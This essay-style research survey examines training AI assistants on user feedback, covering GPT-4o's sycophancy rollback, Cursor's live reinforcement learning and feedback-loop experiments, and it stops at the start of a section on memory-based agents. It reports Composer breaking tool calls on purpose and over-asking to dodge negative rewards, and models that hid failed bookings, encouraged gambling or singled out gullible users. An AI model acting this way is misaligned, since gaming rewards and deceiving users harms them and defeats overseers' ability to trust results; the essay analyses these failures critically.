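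The wider public reached the testers' conclusion in about two days. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. It isn't clear why the public complained when the test users had approved. Perhaps a single flattering answer is pleasant, and people notice the pattern only after seeing several or comparing notes with others.

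Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it didn't want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test compares a new version only with the current one, so each update in a series can pass while the assistant becomes steadily more flattering.

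Daily visits are also a doubtful measure of success, because they don't show why people return. Before the update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

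### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI next trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used that score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

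This is better evidence than a count of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the score measures sycophancy directly. But OpenAI now trains on a sycophancy score and also reports one as proof of success, which brings back a version of the original problem. If the same kind of grader produces both scores, the model could learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. The live figures don't rule this out, because they also depend on what a grader counts as sycophantic.

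OpenAI still uses user behaviour to help train part of GPT-5, the router that sends each query to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. It trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

OpenAI has also added tests for harms that users might not complain about. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced the number of answers falling short of its standards by 65 to 80%. By the release of GPT-5.1, it had added two further tests to its standard pre-launch checks, one for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

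Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tested the model under conditions closer to real use. The company took people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and automatically labelled the results for safety problems. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone's approval. OpenAI warns that usage changes over time and that old conversations are hard to reconstruct faithfully. Like ordinary regret, the method also changes only the latest choice, so it won't show whether a new model would have made a conversation worse over twenty turns.

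Models from companies other than OpenAI also agree with users too much. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* that tested 11 models, including ones from Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Participants consistently preferred the sycophantic models, which suggests why training on user reactions is risky, although the study doesn't show that such training caused the sycophancy.

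Outside researchers have found some improvement in OpenAI's newer models. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol less often supported possibly delusional beliefs or fostered an unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own because the testers neither trained the models nor decided when to release them.

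Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and that they had lost a friend. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one man whose favourite model was GPT-4o started crying when OpenAI decided in early 2026 to retire it altogether. The company had commercial reasons to listen to such users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

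## Cursor's coding assistants, retrained every few hours on live use

A programmer who accepts a suggested edit has more at stake than a chatbot user who leaves a heart, because the edit has to work in the programmer's own project. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on these decisions several times a day. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company's accounts of its live training predate the renaming.

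### Turning accepted suggestions into a reward

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day across all users. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

One solution is a second model that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides weak suggestions. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, mentions that a programmer found such a filter in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022. It used 11 features and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to stop producing weak suggestions. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a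 suggestion with probability p, showing it is worth on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method. The model's choices are partly random, and each update makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. The update changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

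∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability that the model takes that action, R is the reward and J is the average reward. ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely, with a rejection given a third of the weight of an acceptance.

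Showing nothing earns 0, so the model learns nothing directly from staying silent. Suppose it shows a suggestion in some situation with probability q, set by a single adjustable number through a logistic curve. The average push on that number is q(1 − q)(p − 0.25), where p is the probability that the user would accept the suggestion. If p is 65%, the push is 0.1 when q is 50% but only 0.004 when q is 1%. If Tab has wrongly learned to stay silent 99% of the time, it therefore corrects the mistake about 25 times more slowly than it would if q were 50%, which is a mild form of the self-confirming weight.

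### Why the data has to be fresh

The formula is correct only for on-policy data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tab can offer suggestion A, which users accept 45% of the time, or suggestion B, which they accept 75% of the time. Under the simplified reward, the average reward is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. In every 100 suggestions, an old version offers A 80 times, for a total reward of 16, and B 20 times, for a total reward of 10. The formula gives more weight to each appearance of a rare suggestion, so the update still correctly moves the model towards B.

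After several updates, the model offers A and B equally often, and the formula now gives each appearance equal weight. In 100 fresh suggestions, A would earn 10 and B would earn 25. But if the operators reuse the old log, A's 16 outweighs B's 10, and the model moves back towards A, the worse suggestion.

Operators can correct for this by reweighting old records, much as EXP3 does, but the estimates become noisy when the two versions differ a lot. Cursor instead releases each new version to users and collects new data from it. In September 2025 each step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Behdin and colleagues point out that the need for fresh data comes from the training method, not from changes in what programmers want, although frequent releases also help the model keep up with new code libraries.

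### What acceptance leaves out

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had previously accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. Removing 21% of suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected, would raise the acceptance rate by 27%, so by its own measure this is a good result. But Jain doesn't give the underlying rates or explain how Cursor compared the two models, and, as at Lyft, it's impossible to tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from learning on live data.

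Programmers often accept a suggestion before running the code, so the acceptance rate counts it as a success even if they then rewrite it or a fault appears a week later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance could reward making many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub also began optimising for accepted characters that stay in the code.

The acceptance rate also depends on who uses the tool. Cursor describes a study in which junior developers were more likely to accept code from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents, which carry out longer tasks. Even approval by a project's maintainers doesn't show that the code is good. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 sets of changes written with the coding agent Claude Code, but points out that this doesn't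 show whether quality declines over months as a team comes to rely on such tools.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's own agent model, which reads files, edits code and runs commands, often over many steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the simulated coding sessions where most of Composer's training takes place. A programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, so Cursor added training on live use.

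*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described this process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from sessions with the current version of Composer, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests on the new version, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions. If no test shows a significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

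Live training can't produce a good agent from scratch. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, explains that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. In the same interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks adds that a simulator can run one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas a live request produces only one. With a single attempt, it is hard to tell whether the model made a good decision or the task was easy.

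Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

The reported percentages come without starting rates or margins of error. If they are relative changes, and 80% of edits had previously stayed in the code, the new figure would be 81.8%. That gain is modest but useful if further rounds of training add to it.

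Both measures of quality go beyond whether the user accepts the code. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, explains how Cursor uses similar measures to test changes to the software around its models. Cursor tracks how much of an agent's code remains after fixed intervals, and a language model reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. A pasted error report counts against the agent, and moving on to the next feature counts in its favour. But a user may also move on because a fault hasn't appeared yet, and code that nobody reads tends to remain. If Composer's reward includes these signals, its A/B test has the same weakness as OpenAI's launch test of GPT-4o.

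### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending formatted requests called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and a broken call is discarded, which amounts to a score of 0. If the chance of success is p, an attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a task with a 20% chance of success, for example, an attempt averages −0.6, compared with 0 for a broken call.

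The update can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them directly. When attempts at hard tasks keep failing, the update makes those attempts less likely, and other actions, including broken calls, can become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but this behaviour doesn't require intent.

As an example, take 60 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 40 hard ones with a 20% chance:

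| | Attempts every task | Breaks the call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 62 | 54 |
| Failures in the training data | 38 | 6 |
| Reported success rate | 62% | 90% |
| Total reward if Cursor discards broken calls | 24 | 48 |
| Total reward if a broken call scores −1 | 24 | 8 |

Discarding the broken calls doubles the total reward and makes the success rate look much better, although users get eight fewer working results. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, an attempt with any chance of success p is better, because its expected score, 2p − 1, is greater than −1. A smaller penalty, such as −0.5, would still make a broken call score better than an attempt on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

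Cursor deliberately gave Tab a similar way to avoid a negative reward, because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion. Composer's data filter accidentally created a way to avoid negative rewards on work that users had requested.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A clarifying question contains no edit, so Composer learned to ask questions when an edit was risky. Users sometimes want this, since a question is better than an edit based on a misunderstanding. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from continuing to ask, and Jackson and colleagues say that its editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened.

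With the same illustrative rewards, an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2. If a question can raise that chance to 90%, the later edit has an expected reward of 0.8, so asking is useful. If questions can't raise the chance, each one still scores 0, which is better than −0.2. A penalty of 0.3 per question would make a pointless question score worse than the edit, while the useful question would still be worth asking. But a pointless question would still score better than an edit with less than a 35% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues say that they changed the reward to stabilise Composer's behaviour, but they don't say what the change was.

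At Meta, training on hearts had the opposite effect and roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. Whether a model asks too many questions or too few depends on how the scoring treats a turn that doesn't yet finish the job.

### Do real users expose gaming?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit every stage of collecting and scoring the data. They argue that live training also makes hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users who need working code are less forgiving, so each attempted hack helps reveal a flaw in the training system.

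This is plausible when the harm is obvious. Someone who asks for a new feature and gets a failed tool call will notice quickly, even if no engineer thought to test for that failure. But in the broken-call episode, users' annoyance couldn't lower the reward, because Cursor was discarding those examples. In the other episode, live use provided the evidence, but Cursor's staff had to look for it. Jackson and colleagues say that they caught the problem through monitoring, and they don't mention complaints.

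They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but in both episodes the reward did not capture what users wanted.

The argument is weakest when harm appears late. Suppose 1,000 programmers ask an assistant to fix a crash. If it repairs the cause, 900 keep the edit and 9 of those edits fail later. If it only hides the error message, 950 keep the edit and 190 fail later. Training on kept edits would favour hiding the error, even though this leaves only 760 programmers with code that keeps working, compared with 891. If the failures take three months to appear, Cursor could have released more than 400 versions by then. The programmers may also file bug reports in their own projects without connecting the fault to Composer.

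Hacks in simulated training are also easier to detect than this argument suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these workarounds with AI monitoring tools. Cursor's staff had also seen Composer 2 put long chains of reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal during simulated training, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. Hacks found in simulation can also be fixed before they affect customers.

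Both published cases of live gaming are ones that Cursor caught, so they don't show how many others it missed.

The tests before each release don't depend on users' reactions, but like OpenAI's A/B tests, they can miss a gradual decline. If a drop of 0.1 points between versions counted as noise, releases every five hours could, in the worst case, lower the score by 14 points in a month without failing a test. The tests can also leak into training. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* presents a model that Cursor and SpaceX's AI company trained together, partly on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. According to the newsletter *Model Drop*, that data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench, and Cursor left those scores out of the launch.

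### Other ways to learn from developers

Cursor also makes Bugbot, which looks for mistakes in proposed code changes. Bugbot now learns written rules from developers' reactions and replies, and from human reviewers' comments, rather than relying only on offline experiments. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* explains that Bugbot promotes rules as evidence for them accumulates and disables those that stop being useful. A rule that tells Bugbot to ignore a certain kind of bug could become self-confirming, because developers would no longer see reports of such bugs to react to.

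To measure Bugbot's success, Cursor uses an AI to judge which of the reported bugs the programmer fixed before the change was merged. This doesn't show whether the programmer would have fixed a bug without Bugbot's report, although Cursor calls each review "a natural experiment".

Other companies publish less about live training. Greylock's *RL in Real Life*, an investor's essay, names Cognition as another early adopter of live training on accepted suggestions. For SWE-check, a bug-finding agent in its Windsurf editor, Cognition instead adjusted the reward using internal trials, including data on how soon users switched away from the agent. Cognition's partner Applied Compute says no Windsurf customer code went into the training. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes giving a small group of users early access to a later, unfinished model and collecting feedback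 on problems such as overthinking. GitHub trains its edit suggestions against a grader that its engineers designed. A fixed grader gives the model fewer ways to exploit the reward than live data does, but it can still reward the wrong behaviour.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework for learning from use. A separate model reads the user's next message or the result of a tool call, votes several times on whether the previous step was good, bad or neutral, and turns any useful correction into a hint. In tests, an agent matched individual users' preferences after about ten sessions, but those users were simulated, so the result can't support Cursor's claim that real users expose gaming.

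### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

In March 2026 Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between user responses. They argue that each response should then be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result. But a larger result is harder to inspect, and a single response doesn't show which of hundreds of steps caused a failure.

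Longer tasks also make the five-hour cycle harder to sustain. A week-long task would span about 33 releases, so its outcome would be far from on-policy. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the cycle again as tasks grow, which would keep the data closer to on-policy but give engineers fewer chances to correct a bad reward. The problem could become much larger with Projects, a Cursor product for work that lasts months. It can delegate tasks to thousands of subordinate agents, according to *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*.

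Cursor's partial remedy is to give feedback on individual steps. In a long session, one invalid tool call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so penalising it has little effect. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next action. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This works only for mistakes that a person or program has already recognised.

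## Systems that change the people who rate them

A news app can influence its own ratings, because the stories it shows can change what readers like, and the app then trains on their later clicks. The code editor Cursor has less of this influence, because its suggestions probably don't change whether a programmer wants working code.

### How recommendations shift interests

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a user who has an interest score μ for each item, which may be a single video or a whole category. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), or 50% when μ is 0. In their simulation, a click raises the user's interest in the item by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The average change each time the app shows the item is therefore

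δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1).

Suppose δ is 0.01 and two topics start with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so the user clicks on them 62% and 38% of the time. The first score tends to rise and the second to fall, and both move faster as they get further from zero. On the average path, after the app has shown each topic about 330 times, the user clicks on them 90% and 10% of the time. The user's mild preference has become strong, and the click data measures it correctly.

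Jiang and colleagues call interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that interest in an item the app keeps showing is degenerate if it always has some chance of rising when above a threshold and of falling when below it. This condition is mild enough to cover topics people tire of, where each click lowers interest (a negative δ). Interest in such a topic counts as degenerate even though it keeps returning to the middle and its extreme swings are too rare to matter in practice.

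Interest goes to an extreme and stays there only if the steps also have a maximum size and the average step is clearly upward when interest is high and clearly downward when it is low. About half of the simulated items have a negative δ and do not meet these conditions, so Jiang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that interest in every item moves towards an extreme.

The choice of recommender affects how fast a user's interests change. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, recommenders showed a user five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Picking items at random changed the user's interests slowly. When methods favoured items the user was likely to click, both the selection and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. This happened faster with a method that knew the user's exact interests than with methods that had to learn them. Adding a little randomness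 to that method sped up the change, because it uncovered items whose appeal grew even faster, but adding more randomness slowed the change down.

Their main remedies are to keep exploring at random and to add new items at a constant rate or faster, so that the app never has to show any item indefinitely. If the app shows each item at most 100 times and δ is 0.01, interest in that item can move by at most 1. An app that shows five items per round needs one new item every 20 rounds to stay within that limit of 100.

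That may work for individual news stories, but a site can't keep inventing new categories. If reading one story about crime increases interest in the next, a limit on each story won't stop interest in crime from growing. The model rules out this effect by treating items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) criticises that assumption because many recommenders work by exploiting connections between items.

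The model also can't show how common degeneration is, because nobody observes interest directly. The studies of real users that Jiang and colleagues cite, the latest from 2018, had mixed results. One found that film recommendations narrowed over time, several found little sign of an echo chamber in online news, and one found that Facebook users' own choices mattered more than the site's ranking algorithm.

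### When a learner gains from changing its users

In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the method that always chose the items with the highest δ changed interests fastest and collected the most clicks in the long run. An ordinary recommender doesn't have access to δ, but its training may still favour recommendations that change users in profitable ways.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a change can be welcome, but it is a form of cheating when a news recommender is supposed to get better at predicting clicks and instead makes its readers more predictable, or drives away those whose clicks it predicts badly.

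One possible safeguard is to make the learner short-sighted, so that its updates count only the immediate reward. Changing users pays off later, so a short-sighted learner should not pursue it. Krueger and colleagues checked this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to take or to invest. (They use the terms "defect" and "cooperate", from the prisoner's dilemma.) Its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round:

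| | Took last round | Invested last round |
|---|---|---|
| Takes now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invests now | −1 | 0 |

Taking always earns 0.5 more than investing in the current round, but investing adds 1 to the next round's reward. A short-sighted learner should therefore always take, even though this earns −0.5 per round and always investing would earn 0. A learner that invests fails the test, because investing represents giving up reward now to change later conditions.

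Ordinary short-sighted learners passed, but many failed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, an outer loop that trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward had not changed. But a copy that happens to keep investing earns 0 while its rivals earn −0.5, so the outer loop makes more copies of it, even though each copy's own updates push it towards taking. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent selection. They occurred even when the outer loop compared copies on a single round, because a copy that invests now probably invested in the previous round too.

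A simpler learner could fail without any outer loop. It kept an average reward for each action and usually repeated the action with the higher average. Most of its results for investing therefore came after it had already invested, which made investing look better than it was. The learner ended up mostly investing in 10 of 30 runs with a specially chosen starting point, but otherwise it always chose to take.

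Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that invests still loses the 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive, which may be a rival. Swapping reduced investing to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although the rate remained as high as 20% in one case with ten learners and selection after every round.

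In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, seeing a story increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Greater accuracy did not fully explain this, because recommenders with the outer loop also produced more change than equally accurate ones without it once accuracy exceeded 60%, though they produced less below that. Context swapping had little effect on the drift. The researchers think it was unsuitable because the copies of the service soon had different readers who needed different recommendations.

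Companies run a weak version of this outer loop when they test several versions of an assistant and keep the one that users return to most. Each version keeps the same users throughout the test, so its result includes the effect of any habits it creates, even if its replies were scored one at a time in training. Failures were most common in large populations, and companies compare far fewer versions, so the effect of one choice is probably small. Moving users between versions every day would be equivalent to context swapping, but it would also hide any harm that built up over weeks.

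### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Short-sighted training offers no protection when influencing the user raises the system's reward within a single conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already undergone safety training, on feedback from simulated users.

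In each round of training, the model answered 160 simulated users per environment. A second language model played the user and rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The ten best-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down. The update made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, and the new model then produced the next round's conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, in four settings:

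| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | No mention that the booking had failed | To hide the failure |
| Action advice | A good experience after taking a risk | To encourage the risk |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree with even extreme views |

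Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, the trained model praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, and advised her how to avoid notice.

In the booking setting, the reservation software always returned an error that the user could not see. The model tended to get a poor rating when it admitted this. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if it had not yet tried, or to talk the user out of the trip. Users gave their ratings before they could get to the airport and find that they had no ticket.

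The action-advice simulation comes closest to a system that changes its own rater. A simulated user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication. A second model estimates how likely the user is to do it after reading the reply, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model giving the advice learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. Conversations lasted only two turns, so training could reward this behaviour over a very short horizon.

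Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" rather than tampering, because the model mostly exploits tendencies that its users already have. In the therapy setting, for example, the user wants encouragement from the start. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can exploit people's existing weaknesses than that it can lastingly change what they want.

### Targeting 2% of users

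Most people would probably object if a therapy chatbot encouraged an addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. *Gameable* users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the others rewarded good advice. The model received a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

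Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and continued to give the rest suitable advice. An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose ordinary users give good advice 7 out of 10 and harmful advice 2, while gameable users give them 3 and 9:

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 6.92 |
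| Harmful advice for everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful advice for gameable users only | 7.04 |

Targeting produces the highest average rating, but only by 0.12 points. A company watching the overall rating would see a slight improvement, and a random sample of 50 conversations would include about one that was harmful.

The model learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible. In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and non-gameable users, it targeted people who liked red when that was the only sign that they were gameable. When the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, it relied on how the conversation developed and made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with non-gameable users.

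### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent this by adding standard safety examples to each round of training. This had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests were already poor at finding the problem. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original, presumably because few test questions resembled messages from the users it had learned to target.

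A second model, GPT-4o-mini, was used to filter out harmful conversations before each update. Different versions of the filter used a yes-or-no question, a set of written principles, a five-point harm score, or the rejected replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it could stop the trained model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage the user from booking. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

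In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that the filter let through. A filter that classifies each reply correctly can therefore fail to stop a trend across many replies, much as small declines can pass the checks between one Cursor release and the next.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

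Williams and colleagues designed the experiment to make the problem possible. They wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky choices to reliably lead to better ratings. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the harm noticeably worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow influence over many conversations.

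To the objection that most people are sensible, Williams and colleagues reply that a system can learn to exploit even a small minority of users. This is a good answer, but every conversation in their simulation had a rating. At Meta AI, users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages. If exploitable users sent 2% of a million messages and reacted at that rate, they would supply only about 20 hearts. A large company could still collect enough data to learn from these users, but the signal would be far weaker than in the experiment.

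Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tested how much the result depends on the model and the setting. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of the simulated users were gameable. They mainly measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to gameable users than to the others.

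In the therapy setting, larger models targeted gameable users less, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the other two settings they targeted them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting in steps. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only when the researchers also stated the user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but are also better at detecting and exploiting an unstated wish for approval.

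The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues selected the top ten of 160 conversations, so a rare harmful reply with a high rating could easily enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message. If 1% of replies were harmful, at least one would appear in 80% of batches of 160 but in only 5% of groups of five. Safety training that makes harmful replies rare therefore offers more protection when only five replies are compared. In the therapy setting, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, which suggests that the protection came from safety training rather than size.

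Most of the seven safety benchmarks tested did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark did in the advice setting, but not in the therapy setting. These correlations come from only 11 models, and the users were again simulated.

### Evidence from real users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions that went against the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

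In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This supports the assumption that some real people reward replies that may harm them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, rather than a short-term preference that users would later reject. They also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

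A few conversations show why immediate ratings can miss the harm. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs endorsed by Claude showed no regret, so asking them later might not have revealed the problem either. These observations don't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, or that Claude had learned to target anyone.

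The origin of sycophancy is disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found it in models that had not yet had feedback training, but that this result did not hold for OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues cite more direct evidence about feedback training, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which it led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were judging correctness, though, not asking for advice about their own lives.

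Experiments with people also show that flattering replies can change the people who rate them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received sycophantic replies about a conflict became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They trusted the assistant more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

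Other users notice the flattery and dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. Their reaction is a reason not to assume that flattery works on everyone, but the ratings can also become distorted when these users leave. Suppose 500 users like flattery and approve of 60% of replies, while another 500 dislike it and approve of 20%. The overall approval rate is 40%. If half of the second group leaves, the rate rises to about 47%, even though the replies and everyone's tastes have not changed. Krueger and colleagues built this effect into their news simulation, where readers who disliked the stories came back less often.

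It is still unclear how much an assistant changes a person over months of use. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people perceive manipulative chatbot behaviour, used scenarios that each covered a single interaction. It calls for longer studies of whether repeated flattery gradually changes users' trust, reliance and decisions.

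## Agents that repeat whatever was rewarded before

Meta and Cursor changed their models' parameters in response to users' reactions. An agent built on a language model can also learn from outcomes without changes to its parameters. Software stores what the agent did on past tasks and the feedback it received, then copies the relevant records into the prompt for the next task. The model tends to imitate actions recorded as successful, whether or not they helped anyone.

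### Learning from a stored record

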